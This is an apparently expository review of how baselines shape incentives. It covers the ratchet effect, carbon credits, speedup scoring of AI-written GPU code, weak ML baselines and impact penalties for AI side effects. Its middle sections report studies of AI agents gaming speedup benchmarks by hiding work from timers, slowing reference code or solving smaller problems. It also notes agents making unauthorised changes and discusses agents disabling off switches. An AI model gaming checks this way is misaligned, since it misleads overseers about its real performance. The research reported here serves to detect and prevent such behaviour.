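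People respond to this incentive only if they notice it. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, tested the incentive in a large warehouse, where bonuses depended on a worker's speed relative to a target rate. The firm randomly assigned 1,294 new workers to a control group or to a ratcheting scheme, which gave them a reason to slow down because their present speed affected later targets. Output under the ratcheting scheme was 0.1% lower, not a statistically significant difference, whereas a model of fully rational workers had predicted a fall of at least 5.5%. The workers did care about money, since output had risen by 12.5% when the firm first added bonuses with fixed targets to hourly wages.

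A second experiment, with 1,447 workers over ten months, gave workers more time to learn and found a fall of 1.0%. Abeler and colleagues then randomly assigned warehouse workers to a complicated or simple version of the scheme in an online task. When describing the best strategy, 19% of those given the complicated version mentioned the effect on later pay, compared with 44% of those given the simple one. Workers also held back more under the simple version. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that complexity hid the incentive. The confusion kept output up in this warehouse, but the weak response may not carry over to people who understand their targets well.

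Laboratory studies, which usually make the incentive clearer, find more holding back. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, gave participants a real task over two periods and cut the second period's piece rate if they had produced too much in the first. Participants held back significantly when the rule applied to each person's own output. They hardly did so when it applied to a group's total, since each could work at full speed and leave the others to hold back. Groups that could talk beforehand did hold back. Participants who held back were also less productive later, probably because they had practised less. Cardella and Depew also describe an experiment by David Cooper and colleagues with students and managers of Chinese firms, in which participants playing productive firms chose low output to avoid a harder target.

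Competition can remove the ratchet effect. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) observed that workers held back substantially when one firm dealt with one worker, but hardly at all once there was competition in the labour market, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. Evidence from company records is harder to interpret, because the statistical tests in earlier research can indicate a ratchet effect where there is none (Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2024).

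### Carbon credits and predicted emissions

A carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another gas, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere. The buyer can set it against emissions of its own. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the project, so the number of credits depends on a prediction:

credits = predicted emissions − actual emissions

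Suppose a forest would have released 100,000 tonnes without protection and releases 90,000 with it. An accurate prediction earns 10,000 credits. A prediction of 150,000 earns 60,000 credits, and 50,000 of them represent no reduction. If buyers use those credits to justify emissions they would otherwise have cut, the scheme increases total emissions.

When a baseline depends on how much waste a factory makes, its owner can earn carbon credits by making more waste and then destroying it. HFC-23 is a by-product of making a common refrigerant, and the Kyoto Protocol's rules at first counted one tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A plant that made and destroyed 100 tonnes could therefore earn 1.17 million credits. If it ran its process less carefully, made 150 tonnes and destroyed all of it, it could earn another 585,000 credits without reducing emissions any further.

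*Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) looked for this behaviour in the projects that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6, another powerful greenhouse gas, under one of the Protocol's crediting schemes. It compared how much waste gas the plants generated before and after extra gas could earn extra credits. Once it could, every project increased its waste gas to unprecedented levels, which is hard to attribute to chance.

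In 2013, the European Union's emissions trading system stopped accepting credits for destroying HFC-23. The Kigali Amendment, a 2016 addition to the treaty that protects the ozone layer, went further and required its members to destroy this by-product as far as practicable. A factory that has to destroy its HFC-23 anyway can't earn credits by inflating the prediction of what it would emit without them.

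Forest projects are harder to judge because the prediction is about how farmers, loggers and governments will behave over many years. West and colleagues (2023), in *Action Needed to Make Carbon Offsets from Forest Conservation Work for Climate Change Mitigation*, examined 26 projects in six countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia. For each project they built a synthetic control, a weighted combination of similar unprotected areas chosen to match the project area's earlier deforestation. They then used deforestation in the control areas after the project began to estimate what would have happened without the project.

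Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. West and colleagues had enough information to compare credits for 18 projects, and estimated that only 5.4 million (6%) of the 89 million credits these projects expected to produce by 2020 corresponded to reductions in deforestation. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million of the projects' credits, nearly three times the estimated benefit.

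The gap does not show that developers manipulated their forecasts, because an honest forecast will also be too high if deforestation falls across a whole region for reasons nobody foresaw. But developers had considerable freedom to choose the areas and methods behind their forecasts. They also chose where to start projects, and a forest where the approved method overestimates the risk of deforestation is a profitable place to start one. This selection would inflate credits even if every developer followed the rules.

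In *Serious Errors Impair an Assessment of Forest Carbon Projects* (2023), Edward Mitchard and colleagues argued that West and colleagues had used unsuitable deforestation data, which produced poorly matched and unstable controls, and had made calculation errors that further biased the study against finding an effect. They also objected to condemning more than a hundred projects on the evidence of about two dozen. West and colleagues defended their results. Both sides are arguing about an estimate of something that cannot be observed, so the 6% figure is much less certain than the general finding that a developer's own forecast is a poor basis for payment.

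Verra, which certifies most of these credits, changed its method in November 2023. Developers no longer forecast deforestation themselves. Instead, Verra uses data for a whole country or region and divides the expected loss among places according to their risk. This greatly reduces a developer's influence over the baseline, although the regional forecast may still be wrong and developers still choose which forests to enrol.

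### Speedup as a score for AI-written code

Developers who train AI systems to write faster programs usually score a new program by its speedup, the reference program's time divided by the new program's time. There are several ways to raise a speedup from 2 to 4:

| | Reference time | New program's real time | New program's recorded time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 ms | 5 ms | 5 ms | 2 |
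| Faster program | 10 ms | 2.5 ms | 2.5 ms | 4 |
| False timing | 10 ms | 5 ms | 2.5 ms | 4 |
| Slower reference | 20 ms | 5 ms | 5 ms | 4 |

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write GPU programs by rewarding speedup. The tasks came from KernelBench, a public benchmark of 250 problems with a reference program for each. In an early version, 82 of the model's 250 programs did some of their work where the timer did not record it. The apparent overall speedup was 18-fold, although the computation itself was no faster. Other programs solved a smaller problem than the task specified or reused stored answers.

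Li and colleagues changed the timer so that it waited for all the work to finish. They also had a second model inspect sudden jumps in the score and limited how strongly any one high score could affect training. The final system had an average speedup of 3.12 and a median of 1.42.

Most documented exploits of speedup scores falsify the new program's time or skip some of its work, and leave the reference alone. The few documented cases of an AI system slowing the reference come from deliberate attacks. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told AI agents to find ways of passing KernelBench's checks without doing the task. On one task, an agent that could read the checking program slowed the reference and obtained a reported speedup of 93,862. Agents with this access succeeded in the same way twice, but none did so in 49 attempts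 without it.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an agent that added time to the baseline and also altered the test in another way. These changes produced most of its reported 5.1x speedup. Thaman presents the example as a synthetic reconstruction of patterns that recurred across runs.

How evaluators time the reference affects this risk. Li and colleagues ran the reference and the new program many times in random order on the same processor, so that changes in the processor's condition would affect both. This removes shared noise, but if the new program can reach the reference while both are running, it may be able to interfere with it. Timing the reference separately prevents this but gives up some of the protection against noise.

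False gains are common in tests of AI-written code, although studies define them differently. Shetty and Jain (2025) examined attempts at GSO, a benchmark in which models must match at least 95% of the speedup a human expert achieved on real software. Their detector, which used another language model, classed 30% of attempts as cheating on average. In 18% of all attempts, the model cheated and still passed the correctness tests. Many of these attempts then fell short of the required speedup, since crude tricks seldom reached it.

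More optimisation can make the problem worse. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* gave agents one set of tests and kept another hidden. On KernelBench, 73.8% of optimisations improved the visible result without improving the hidden one. The share of such cases in the study rose from 26.4% to 57.8% as the number of optimisation steps rose from 10 to 100. Some of these agents may have overfitted their programs to the visible tests without tampering with the timer, but their speedups still didn't carry over to the hidden tests.

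Better checks can block many exploits. Zhong and colleagues had one agent repeatedly attack KernelBench's checks while another, running on the same model, repaired them. They then asked a stronger model to carry out exploits that other teams had reported, and its success rate fell from 62% against the original checks to zero against the repaired ones. The repairs also blocked one legitimate way of loading code, because the researchers had tested them only against the reference solution.

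### SOL-ExecBench and the hardware limit

Even when timing is measured perfectly, a speedup depends on how good the reference program is. A program that runs ten times as fast as a poor reference may still be ten times slower than the hardware allows. In March 2026 the chip company NVIDIA released a benchmark meant to show this gap. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) call the usual reference a "mutable software baseline" and propose measuring programs against a "speed-of-light" limit instead.

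The benchmark has 235 problems drawn from 124 AI models. For each problem, a tool counts the arithmetic operations and the data that the processor has to move. It then estimates the shortest possible running time:

T_limit = the larger of (operations / peak computing rate) and (data moved / peak memory rate)

A program with running time T scores

(T_base − T_limit) / [(T − T_limit) + (T_base − T_limit)]

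where T_base is the time of the baseline program for that release of the benchmark. A program that matches this baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1.0. An incorrect program scores zero.

With a limit of 50 milliseconds and a baseline of 100, a program that takes 200 milliseconds scores 0.25, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that takes 50 scores 1.0. If NVIDIA later replaces the baseline with a program that takes 75 milliseconds, the program that scored 0.67 now scores 0.5, although its speed hasn't changed. The new measure still depends on a software baseline, so scores from different releases are not directly comparable. But entrants cannot change that baseline, and within a release a faster correct program always scores higher on the same problem.

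For this test, Lin and colleagues gave the original reference programs a score of 0.5. NVIDIA's own AI agents wrote solutions with a median score of 0.732, which corresponds to closing about 63% of the gap between the reference and the limit. Solutions that beat the reference then became the baseline for future entrants, who would score only 0.5 for matching them. NVIDIA keeps these baseline programs private and may replace them as better ones appear.

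The benchmark's checks rejected 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5%, for gaming. The most common offence, in 6.4% of submissions, was to calculate with less numerical precision than the problem required. Others tampered with the timer, hid work from it or reused earlier results. None of the categories Lin and colleagues list involved slowing the reference. The benchmark prepares reference timings separately and runs each submission in isolation, so a submission would have little opportunity to slow the reference.

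The hardware limit is estimated for a particular way of doing the calculation, so a program that finds a shorter way can beat it. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by another that has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The reference performs the full multiplication, while the program that Li and colleagues report scales each row instead and runs 64 times as fast. A limit calculated from the full multiplication could have been slower than this legitimate solution.

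*D2K-Bench* (2026) had the same problem with Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training. Rewritten versions could run faster than the limit derived from the reference, so the benchmark does not report this score. Lin and colleagues treat any result below the limit as a reason to investigate both the program and the limit. This is sensible because timing alone cannot distinguish a clever optimisation from cheating.

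By November 2026, AI-written programs were scoring well above the benchmark's midpoint. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that led three of the benchmark's four public rankings on 11 November, with average scores between 0.82 and 0.91. On the 209 problems in those rankings, its programs were 4.40 times as fast as NVIDIA's baseline. The agents never saw the official scores during their search, but they found ways to cheat the team's own tests, so the team had to add checks.

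The Amazon results show how much the choice of baseline matters. The programs as of 10 November had an official speedup of 4.47. On Amazon's own machines, the speedup was 11.2 when measured against the output of torch.compile, a standard tool that automatically speeds up AI code. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to their processors' higher clock speed, which multiplied the result by about 1.19, and to torch.compile being a weaker baseline, which multiplied it by about 2.11. They recommend relying on the lower figure.

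Baselines can also go out of date. *FastKernels* (2026) compares programs with the software that companies use to run AI models, and fixes the version of that software for each release of the benchmark. In the four months before the version was fixed, the reference times for a typical model drifted by 1% to 9%. A program 5% faster than the old version could lose its advantage to an ordinary software update.

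### Weak baselines in published research

A researcher who presents a new method usually chooses what to compare it with, so she can make it look faster by choosing a slow version of the older method. Suppose a new machine-learning method solves an equation to within 5% in one second. A standard program takes two seconds to get within 5% on a coarse grid, and 100 seconds to get within 1% on a finer one. The new method is twice as fast at equal accuracy, but comparing it with the 100-second run makes it appear 100 times as fast.

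In *Weak Baselines and Reporting Biases Lead to Overoptimism in Machine Learning for Fluid-Related Partial Differential Equations*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed articles that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline. In McGreivy and Hakim's view, a fair comparison holds either accuracy or running time equal and uses an efficient standard method.

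The audit shows that the comparisons were weak, not that the researchers meant to mislead. Tuning an older method takes skill and time, and doing it well makes the new method look worse, so researchers who skip this work will tend to get more impressive results even if they don't mean to exaggerate. McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers leave negative results unpublished, so the published comparisons probably give too favourable a picture of the field. The 79% figure applies to claims of superiority in one area of research, and other fields may be better or worse.

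Reporting several baselines shows how much a speedup depends on the baseline chosen. Li and colleagues did this for 50 complete AI models in KernelBench. Their programs were on average 2.96 times as fast as the benchmark's reference code, but only 1.98 times as fast after torch.compile had optimised that code, and 1.62 times as fast with another of the tool's settings. On single operations, the unmodified reference code gave the smallest average speedup, so readers cannot correct for a weak baseline with one standard discount.

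A reported advantage may also disappear when someone measures it again. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari et al., 2026) cites a study that re-evaluated four code benchmarks by timing each program 30 times. Only 6.11% of the programs labelled as fast were significantly faster than the standard versions. Noise is a problem here as well as weak comparisons, because picking the best of many timings also means picking the luckiest. HPCAgent-Bench counts a speedup only if repeated timings differ by more than chance would explain, and otherwise records the program as exactly as fast as its baseline.

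## Penalising AI systems for departing from a baseline

Some AI researchers want to reward a system for staying close to a baseline, whereas the shop manager and the researcher with a new method look better the further they get ahead of theirs. They hope to prevent side effects, the unwanted changes a system makes while doing its task. If a designer rewards a robot only for carrying a box across a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest route, the robot will knock the vase over. Nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone, so these AI researchers propose a general penalty for changing the world.

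### The impact penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the penalty a general form. At each step, the AI agent receives

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

A state is a complete description of the agent and its surroundings at one moment. The function d measures how far the current state deviates from the baseline state, and the weight β sets how heavily the agent is penalised for that deviation. Suppose that breaking a vase or a few eggs carries a weighted penalty of 5. If going round the vase takes longer and reduces the agent's reward by 1, the agent goes round it. If its task is to make an omelette for a reward of 50, it breaks the eggs despite the penalty.

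*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the baseline in this field is a reference for measuring impact, not a value for judging performance. Subtracting a baseline that the agent cannot influence from its score doesn't affect which action scores best, but penalising the agent for distance from that baseline can. Suppose a robot can do its job equally well whether it leaves the room at 18 degrees or at 22. If it is penalised for departing from the baseline temperature, it will choose 18 when the baseline is 18 and 22 when the baseline is 22. A badly chosen baseline can therefore distort the agent's behaviour even if the agent cannot influence the baseline.

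### Three baselines on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues compare baselines using a vase on a conveyor belt. If nobody removes the vase, it falls off the end and breaks. The agent earns 50 for taking it off the belt, and the designers want it to do that and then leave the vase alone. The baseline state at step t could be any of these:

- Starting state: the state in which the agent began.
- Inaction: the state at step t if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
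- Stepwise inaction: the state at step t if the agent had acted as it did until step t − 1, and then done nothing instead of taking its latest action.

The starting state works well as a baseline for the vase, which was whole at the beginning, but it fails when other people change things. Suppose the belt carries a plate of sushi to a customer, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square, which it can reach just as quickly without touching the sushi. The agent couldn't return to the starting state after the customer ate the sushi, so it takes the plate off the belt to avoid the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

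*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact test for interference. The test sets the task reward to zero, so that only the penalty remains, and compares other courses of action with a default, such as doing nothing. If any of them scores better than the default, the penalty itself gives the agent a reason to interfere. The starting-state baseline fails this test in the sushi restaurant, because even an agent with no task would take the plate.

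The inaction baseline passes the sushi test because the customer eats the sushi whether or not the agent exists, so an agent with no task can match the baseline exactly by doing nothing. Problems arise when the agent does something useful. Suppose the vase would break at step 4 by default, the task lasts 20 steps, and the agent incurs a penalty of 2 for every step at which the vase is whole but would otherwise have been broken. The agent can take the vase off the belt at the first step and then either keep it safe or put it straight back, in which case it breaks at step 5.

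| Behaviour | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take it off and keep it safe | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| Take it off and put it straight back | 50 | 2 | 48 |

The agent does best by collecting its reward and then letting the vase break. Researchers call this offsetting, because the agent cancels the effect of its own earlier action.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting. The agent is penalised once, when it lifts the vase off the belt. From then on the baseline includes the rescued vase, so doing nothing incurs no penalty, and putting the vase back would be a new departure.

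In its simplest form, however, the stepwise baseline does not capture delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a safe vase onto the belt. The vase is still whole at the next step, so the agent is penalised little or not at all for the damage to come. The agent is also not penalised when the vase breaks, because the vase would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that last step.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what would happen if the agent did nothing more. The agent runs one simulation from the state its action produces and another from the state it would be in had it not acted. The vase breaks in the first simulation and survives in the second, so the agent receives a penalty for the difference as soon as it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single future step, while Krakovna and colleagues (2018) compare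 them at every future step, giving later steps less weight.

### Ways to measure deviation

The penalty also needs a measure of how far apart two states are. If the measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state, which is an obvious choice, an agent that breaks one vase has already incurred the largest possible penalty, because it can never get back. The penalty then gives it no reason to spare the next hundred.

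To solve this problem, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which counts how many other states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks with the number of steps needed, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. The deviation of the current state s from the baseline state s′ is

d(s, s′) = average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

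Suppose a room has three vases, each whole or broken, which gives eight possible arrangements. An arrangement counts as reachable however many steps it takes. If all the vases are whole in the baseline state, all eight arrangements are reachable from it. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable, a deviation of 4/8 = 0.5. Breaking all three leaves one, a deviation of 7/8, so the agent now has a reason to stop after breaking the first.

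Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues proposed, measures changes in the agent's ability to pursue a range of goals. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Q(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to earn over time after taking action a in state s. The penalty is

Σ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, doing nothing)|

summed over the extra reward functions and divided by a scaling factor. Random goals can work because a single act often affects many goals at once. Spilling paint on a factory floor, for example, hinders every job that needs a clean floor. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect.

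Relative reachability penalises an agent only for losing options, while attainable utility preservation also penalises it for gaining them. The difference matters if the agent is about to be switched off. Disabling the switch would let it keep options it would otherwise lose, which counts as a gain, so relative reachability does not penalise it. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also discourages useful changes.

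### Results in gridworlds

Both teams tested their ideas in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. Krakovna and colleagues used the sushi restaurant, the vase, and a room where the quickest route pushes a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. They scored the desired behaviour as 1 and the unsafe behaviour as 0. For the version of relative reachability that takes the number of steps into account, the results were:

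| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Usually leaves the sushi (0.8) | Keeps the vase safe (0.98) | Pushes the box into the corner (0) |
| Starting state | Takes the sushi (0) | Keeps the vase safe | Avoids the corner |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi | Puts the vase back (0) | Avoids the corner |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi | Keeps the vase safe | Avoids the corner |

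In the sushi and vase tests, an agent with no penalty behaved better than an agent with the wrong baseline. The researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the best, so an unlucky choice of weight does not explain the failures.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed only their method's baseline. The agent put a rescued vase back on the belt under the inaction baseline, and blocked a pallet on its way to a person when the baseline was the starting state. The full method, with the stepwise baseline and rollouts, passed all five of their tests, including one in which the agent had to let itself be switched off. A version without rollouts failed that test because it compared outcomes only one step ahead. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step, so with the settings they used, the penalty for disabling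 it now was 1 instead of the 250 that a comparison with being shut down would have given.

The measure of deviation can also change which baselines work. When Krakovna and colleagues counted only whether a state could be reached, and not how quickly, the agent using relative reachability with the inaction baseline stopped putting the vase back after rescuing it. It could reverse the rescue at any time, so the rescue incurred no penalty to offset.

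These experiments are good evidence that each baseline creates the incentive the theory predicts, but the worlds were tiny. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent had a perfect simulator of what would happen if it did nothing. Their exact measure also compares every pair of states, which is impractical in much larger worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in larger simulated worlds. With a single random extra reward function, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects.

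### The trade-off between delayed effects and offsetting

The stepwise baseline did best in the gridworlds, but in their 2020 paper Krakovna and colleagues recommended returning to a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start. Their example is an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

Suppose an agent loses 10 points for a broken vase and 1 point for the time it takes to close the door. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent loses 10 points when it opens the door, because the simulation predicts that the vase will break. Once the door is open, the baseline includes a broken vase, so closing the door does not restore those points. The agent loses 11 points in total if it closes the door and 10 if it leaves it open. Under the inaction baseline, the vase is intact because the agent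 never left home, so the agent loses 10 points for leaving the door open and only 1 for closing it.

The agent influences the stepwise baseline because each action changes the starting point for the next comparison. Once it opens the door, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no further reason to prevent the damage. The agent does not open the door in order to move the baseline, unlike a factory owner who makes more waste gas to earn credits.

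In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), explains that designers sometimes want offsetting. They want the agent to close the door, which undoes only a means to an end, but not to put the vase back on the belt, which undoes the purpose of the task. The inaction baseline encourages both, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither. In her more serious example, a car must accelerate to reach its destination. Under the stepwise baseline, it is penalised for a predicted collision with a pedestrian as soon as it speeds up, so it then has no incentive to stop at the red light.

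Krakovna suggests using the inaction baseline and choosing a task reward that prevents the bad kind of offsetting. In the earlier vase example, the agent could earn 3 for every step that the vase is off the belt, instead of 50 for removing it. Keeping the vase safe for 20 steps would then earn 60 minus a penalty of 34, a total of 26. Putting it straight back on the belt would earn 3 minus a penalty of 2, a total of 1. If designers cannot change the reward, they could restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward, so that the baseline includes the rescued vase from then on.

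Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, have three objections to rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains done:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects.
- Some tasks have no point at which they are done, and earn rewards throughout.
- An agent that keeps earning after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

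Krakovna argues that designers must in any case specify what the agent should achieve. This is reasonable for a vase, but Lindner and colleagues point out that most tasks have too many consequences for a designer to reward each one. They suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of completing a task from the effects of the steps taken to complete it. The agent could then undo only the effects of the steps, so it would keep the vase safe and close the door. This method requires a reliable causal model, and they leave open how to extend it to tasks without a clear goal.

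*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) considers a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at a time and compares its plan with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would have a reason to close a door it had just opened, but not to reverse something it did years ago. Naiff and Goel think this long-term offsetting is more dangerous, because people may have made decisions that rely on the change.

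### When doing nothing is dangerous

Lindner and colleagues also object that doing nothing is not always safe. If an agent driving on a motorway stops steering, the car will probably crash. The stepwise baseline is especially vulnerable because it compares each action with what would happen if the agent stopped acting at that moment. Inaction from the start has the same problem if the agent took over a car that was already moving.

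Krakovna and colleagues noticed a related problem in 2018. When an agent drives along a winding road, the default outcome is always a crash, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Attainable utility preservation also penalises the agent for avoiding the crash, because steering preserves many abilities that the agent would otherwise lose, and the penalty counts this as a large change. The agent therefore steers only if the task reward outweighs the penalty.

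One reply is that the baseline was not meant to be safe. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe it as what happens by default, and say its purpose is to filter out events the agent did not cause, such as a customer eating sushi or a stranger falling ill while the agent does nothing. This answers the complaint that a baseline may contain bad events, but it does not solve the problem for an agent driving a car. The car is heading for a crash because the agent is in control of it, and a penalty for departing from that baseline still discourages the agent from preventing the crash.

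*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that also shows how this view of the baseline can cause problems. Its gridworld is based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent has to reach a goal and can smash vats in its way. The experiment used a penalty similar to attainable utility preservation, with a stepwise inaction baseline, and penalised only losses.

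When nobody was trapped, the penalty worked very well, raising the proportion of vats left intact in the simplest layout from 3.8% to 99.5%. When a person was inside the vat, an agent without the penalty rescued them 98.7% of the time, but only because the vat was on its route. The penalty reduced the rescue rate to 0.3%. It penalised the agent for smashing the vat but not for leaving the person inside, because the person would have stayed trapped by default.

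Tong and colleagues then added a term that estimates how an action changes the other person's prospects compared with doing nothing. This term keeps its sign, so an improvement on the baseline earns a reward instead of a penalty. The rescue rate rose to 99.8%, and when nobody was trapped the agent still left 99.2% of the vats intact. The test was small and involved only one moral choice, but the researchers added each term separately, so the cause of the improvement is clear.

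Another reply is to choose a better default than doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a car's default could be to follow the road, though they found it hard to define such a default for every task. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed an inaction baseline that compares the world with one where nobody had ever switched the agent on. If a human would otherwise have been driving, that baseline includes somebody steering, but the designer has to predict what the human would have done. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a baseline from a 2021 blog post by Kosoy, which uses the expected results of an agent that always leaves the decision to a human.

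### Setting the weight

Even with a suitable baseline, the penalty weight β is hard to choose. The agent does nothing if β is too high, and the penalty does not prevent harm if it is too low. A designer might start high and lower the weight until the agent becomes useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be so narrow that the designer skips over it, going from an idle agent to a dangerous one. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent never reached its goal when the weight was above 1, because reaching it ended the run, which counted as losing every other option.

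The problem is worse in a world where small causes have large effects. If an agent can predict how its movements will eventually alter the weather, every action takes it far from the baseline. A penalty strong enough to prevent a disaster may also stop the agent from moving at all. Better predictions worsen the problem because they reveal more differences. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact histories, so that unpredictable differences average out.

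If a penalty measures the wrong kind of deviation, changing its weight cannot correct it. In Lindner and colleagues' example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Naiff and Goel describe how an agent can get round a penalty based on its own abilities. If the agent is penalised for gaining power, it can build a second agent that it does not control and let that one gain the power instead.

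Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight adjust itself. Several weaker AI models, which they call overseers, score each action the main agent is considering. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

usefulness − λ × Σ |overseer's score for the action − overseer's score for the baseline action|

After each step, the weight λ rises if the action caused harm and falls if it did not. With a target of one violation in ten steps and the settings they used, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays level on average when one step in ten causes a violation.

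They tested this in text-based adventure games where players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. The games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was whichever available action involved the fewest ethical violations. A step counted as a violation only if the agent did worse than that. The averages over ten runs of one game were:

| Target violation rate | Actual violation rate | Game reward |
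|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always take the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The agent could avoid about two fifths of the violations without clearly losing reward, but stricter targets reduced its reward. The proof that the method's long-run rate of harm will not exceed the target assumes that the baseline action is harmless, which Overman and Bayati list as a limitation. If doing nothing caused a crash, each crash would raise the weight and push the agent closer to doing nothing, making further crashes more likely.

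### Side effects of language-model agents

AI agents built on language models now edit files, send messages and change records, so side effects are a practical problem. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent finishes a harmless task but causes unintended damage, such as deleting unrelated files. Users may not notice the damage because the task appears to have gone well.

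Attainable utility preservation has seen some use in language models. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes it as one of five parts of a design for systems that accept human correction. The paper reports that a version of the penalty works for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, but that agents using tools for hours would need richer training data.

Other researchers penalise particular harms without using a general baseline. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents could do favours for one team that might harm an absent team. A penalty for harming the absent team reduced the share of these risky favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours the agents agreed to do from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the improvement came from the agents helping less.

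*RLVP* (2026) avoided this loss by penalising only destructive actions that a program could check for, and giving credit for the safe alternative. Agents trained this way took a sixth as many destructive actions as agents trained on results alone, and issued more productive commands. However, the penalty covers only the actions its designers thought of.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares an agent's changes with what the user authorised, rather than with what would have happened otherwise. It tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A typical error was to answer a customer's email and also comment on a related internal ticket. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The second figure fell to 4.1% when the researchers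 excluded ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first.

A list of permitted changes does not require anyone to predict what would have happened without the agent, and it is shorter than a list of everything the agent must leave alone. But somebody has to write a list for each task, and any change not on it counts as a violation, whether harmless, helpful or disastrous.

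## When a comparison hides the absolute level: group gaps and marginal AI risk

A comparison can look better, or stay the same, while both things compared get worse. The shop manager looked better by comparison when a new supermarket took more customers from her neighbour than from her. The same can happen when developers judge an AI system's fairness by the gap in its accuracy between two groups, and when AI companies judge a new model by how much it adds to existing risk.

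### Accuracy gaps between groups

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to tell which patients have a disease. The patients belong to two equally large groups. The classifier is right for 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, and its developers are considering two changes:

| | First group | Second group | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 80% |
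| Change A | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 70% |
| Change B | 92% | 80% | 12 points | 86% |

Change B gives both groups better results. Change A helps nobody, and 20 in every 100 patients in the first group lose a correct diagnosis, but it ranks best if we look only at the gap between the groups.

Change A is also much easier to make than Change B, which needs better data or a better model. If the classifier only answers yes or no, the developers can make Change A by replacing half of its answers for the first group with coin flips. Half the answers are then right 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, which averages 70%. The developers control both numbers being compared, so they can close the gap by lowering the higher one.

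### The levelling-down objection

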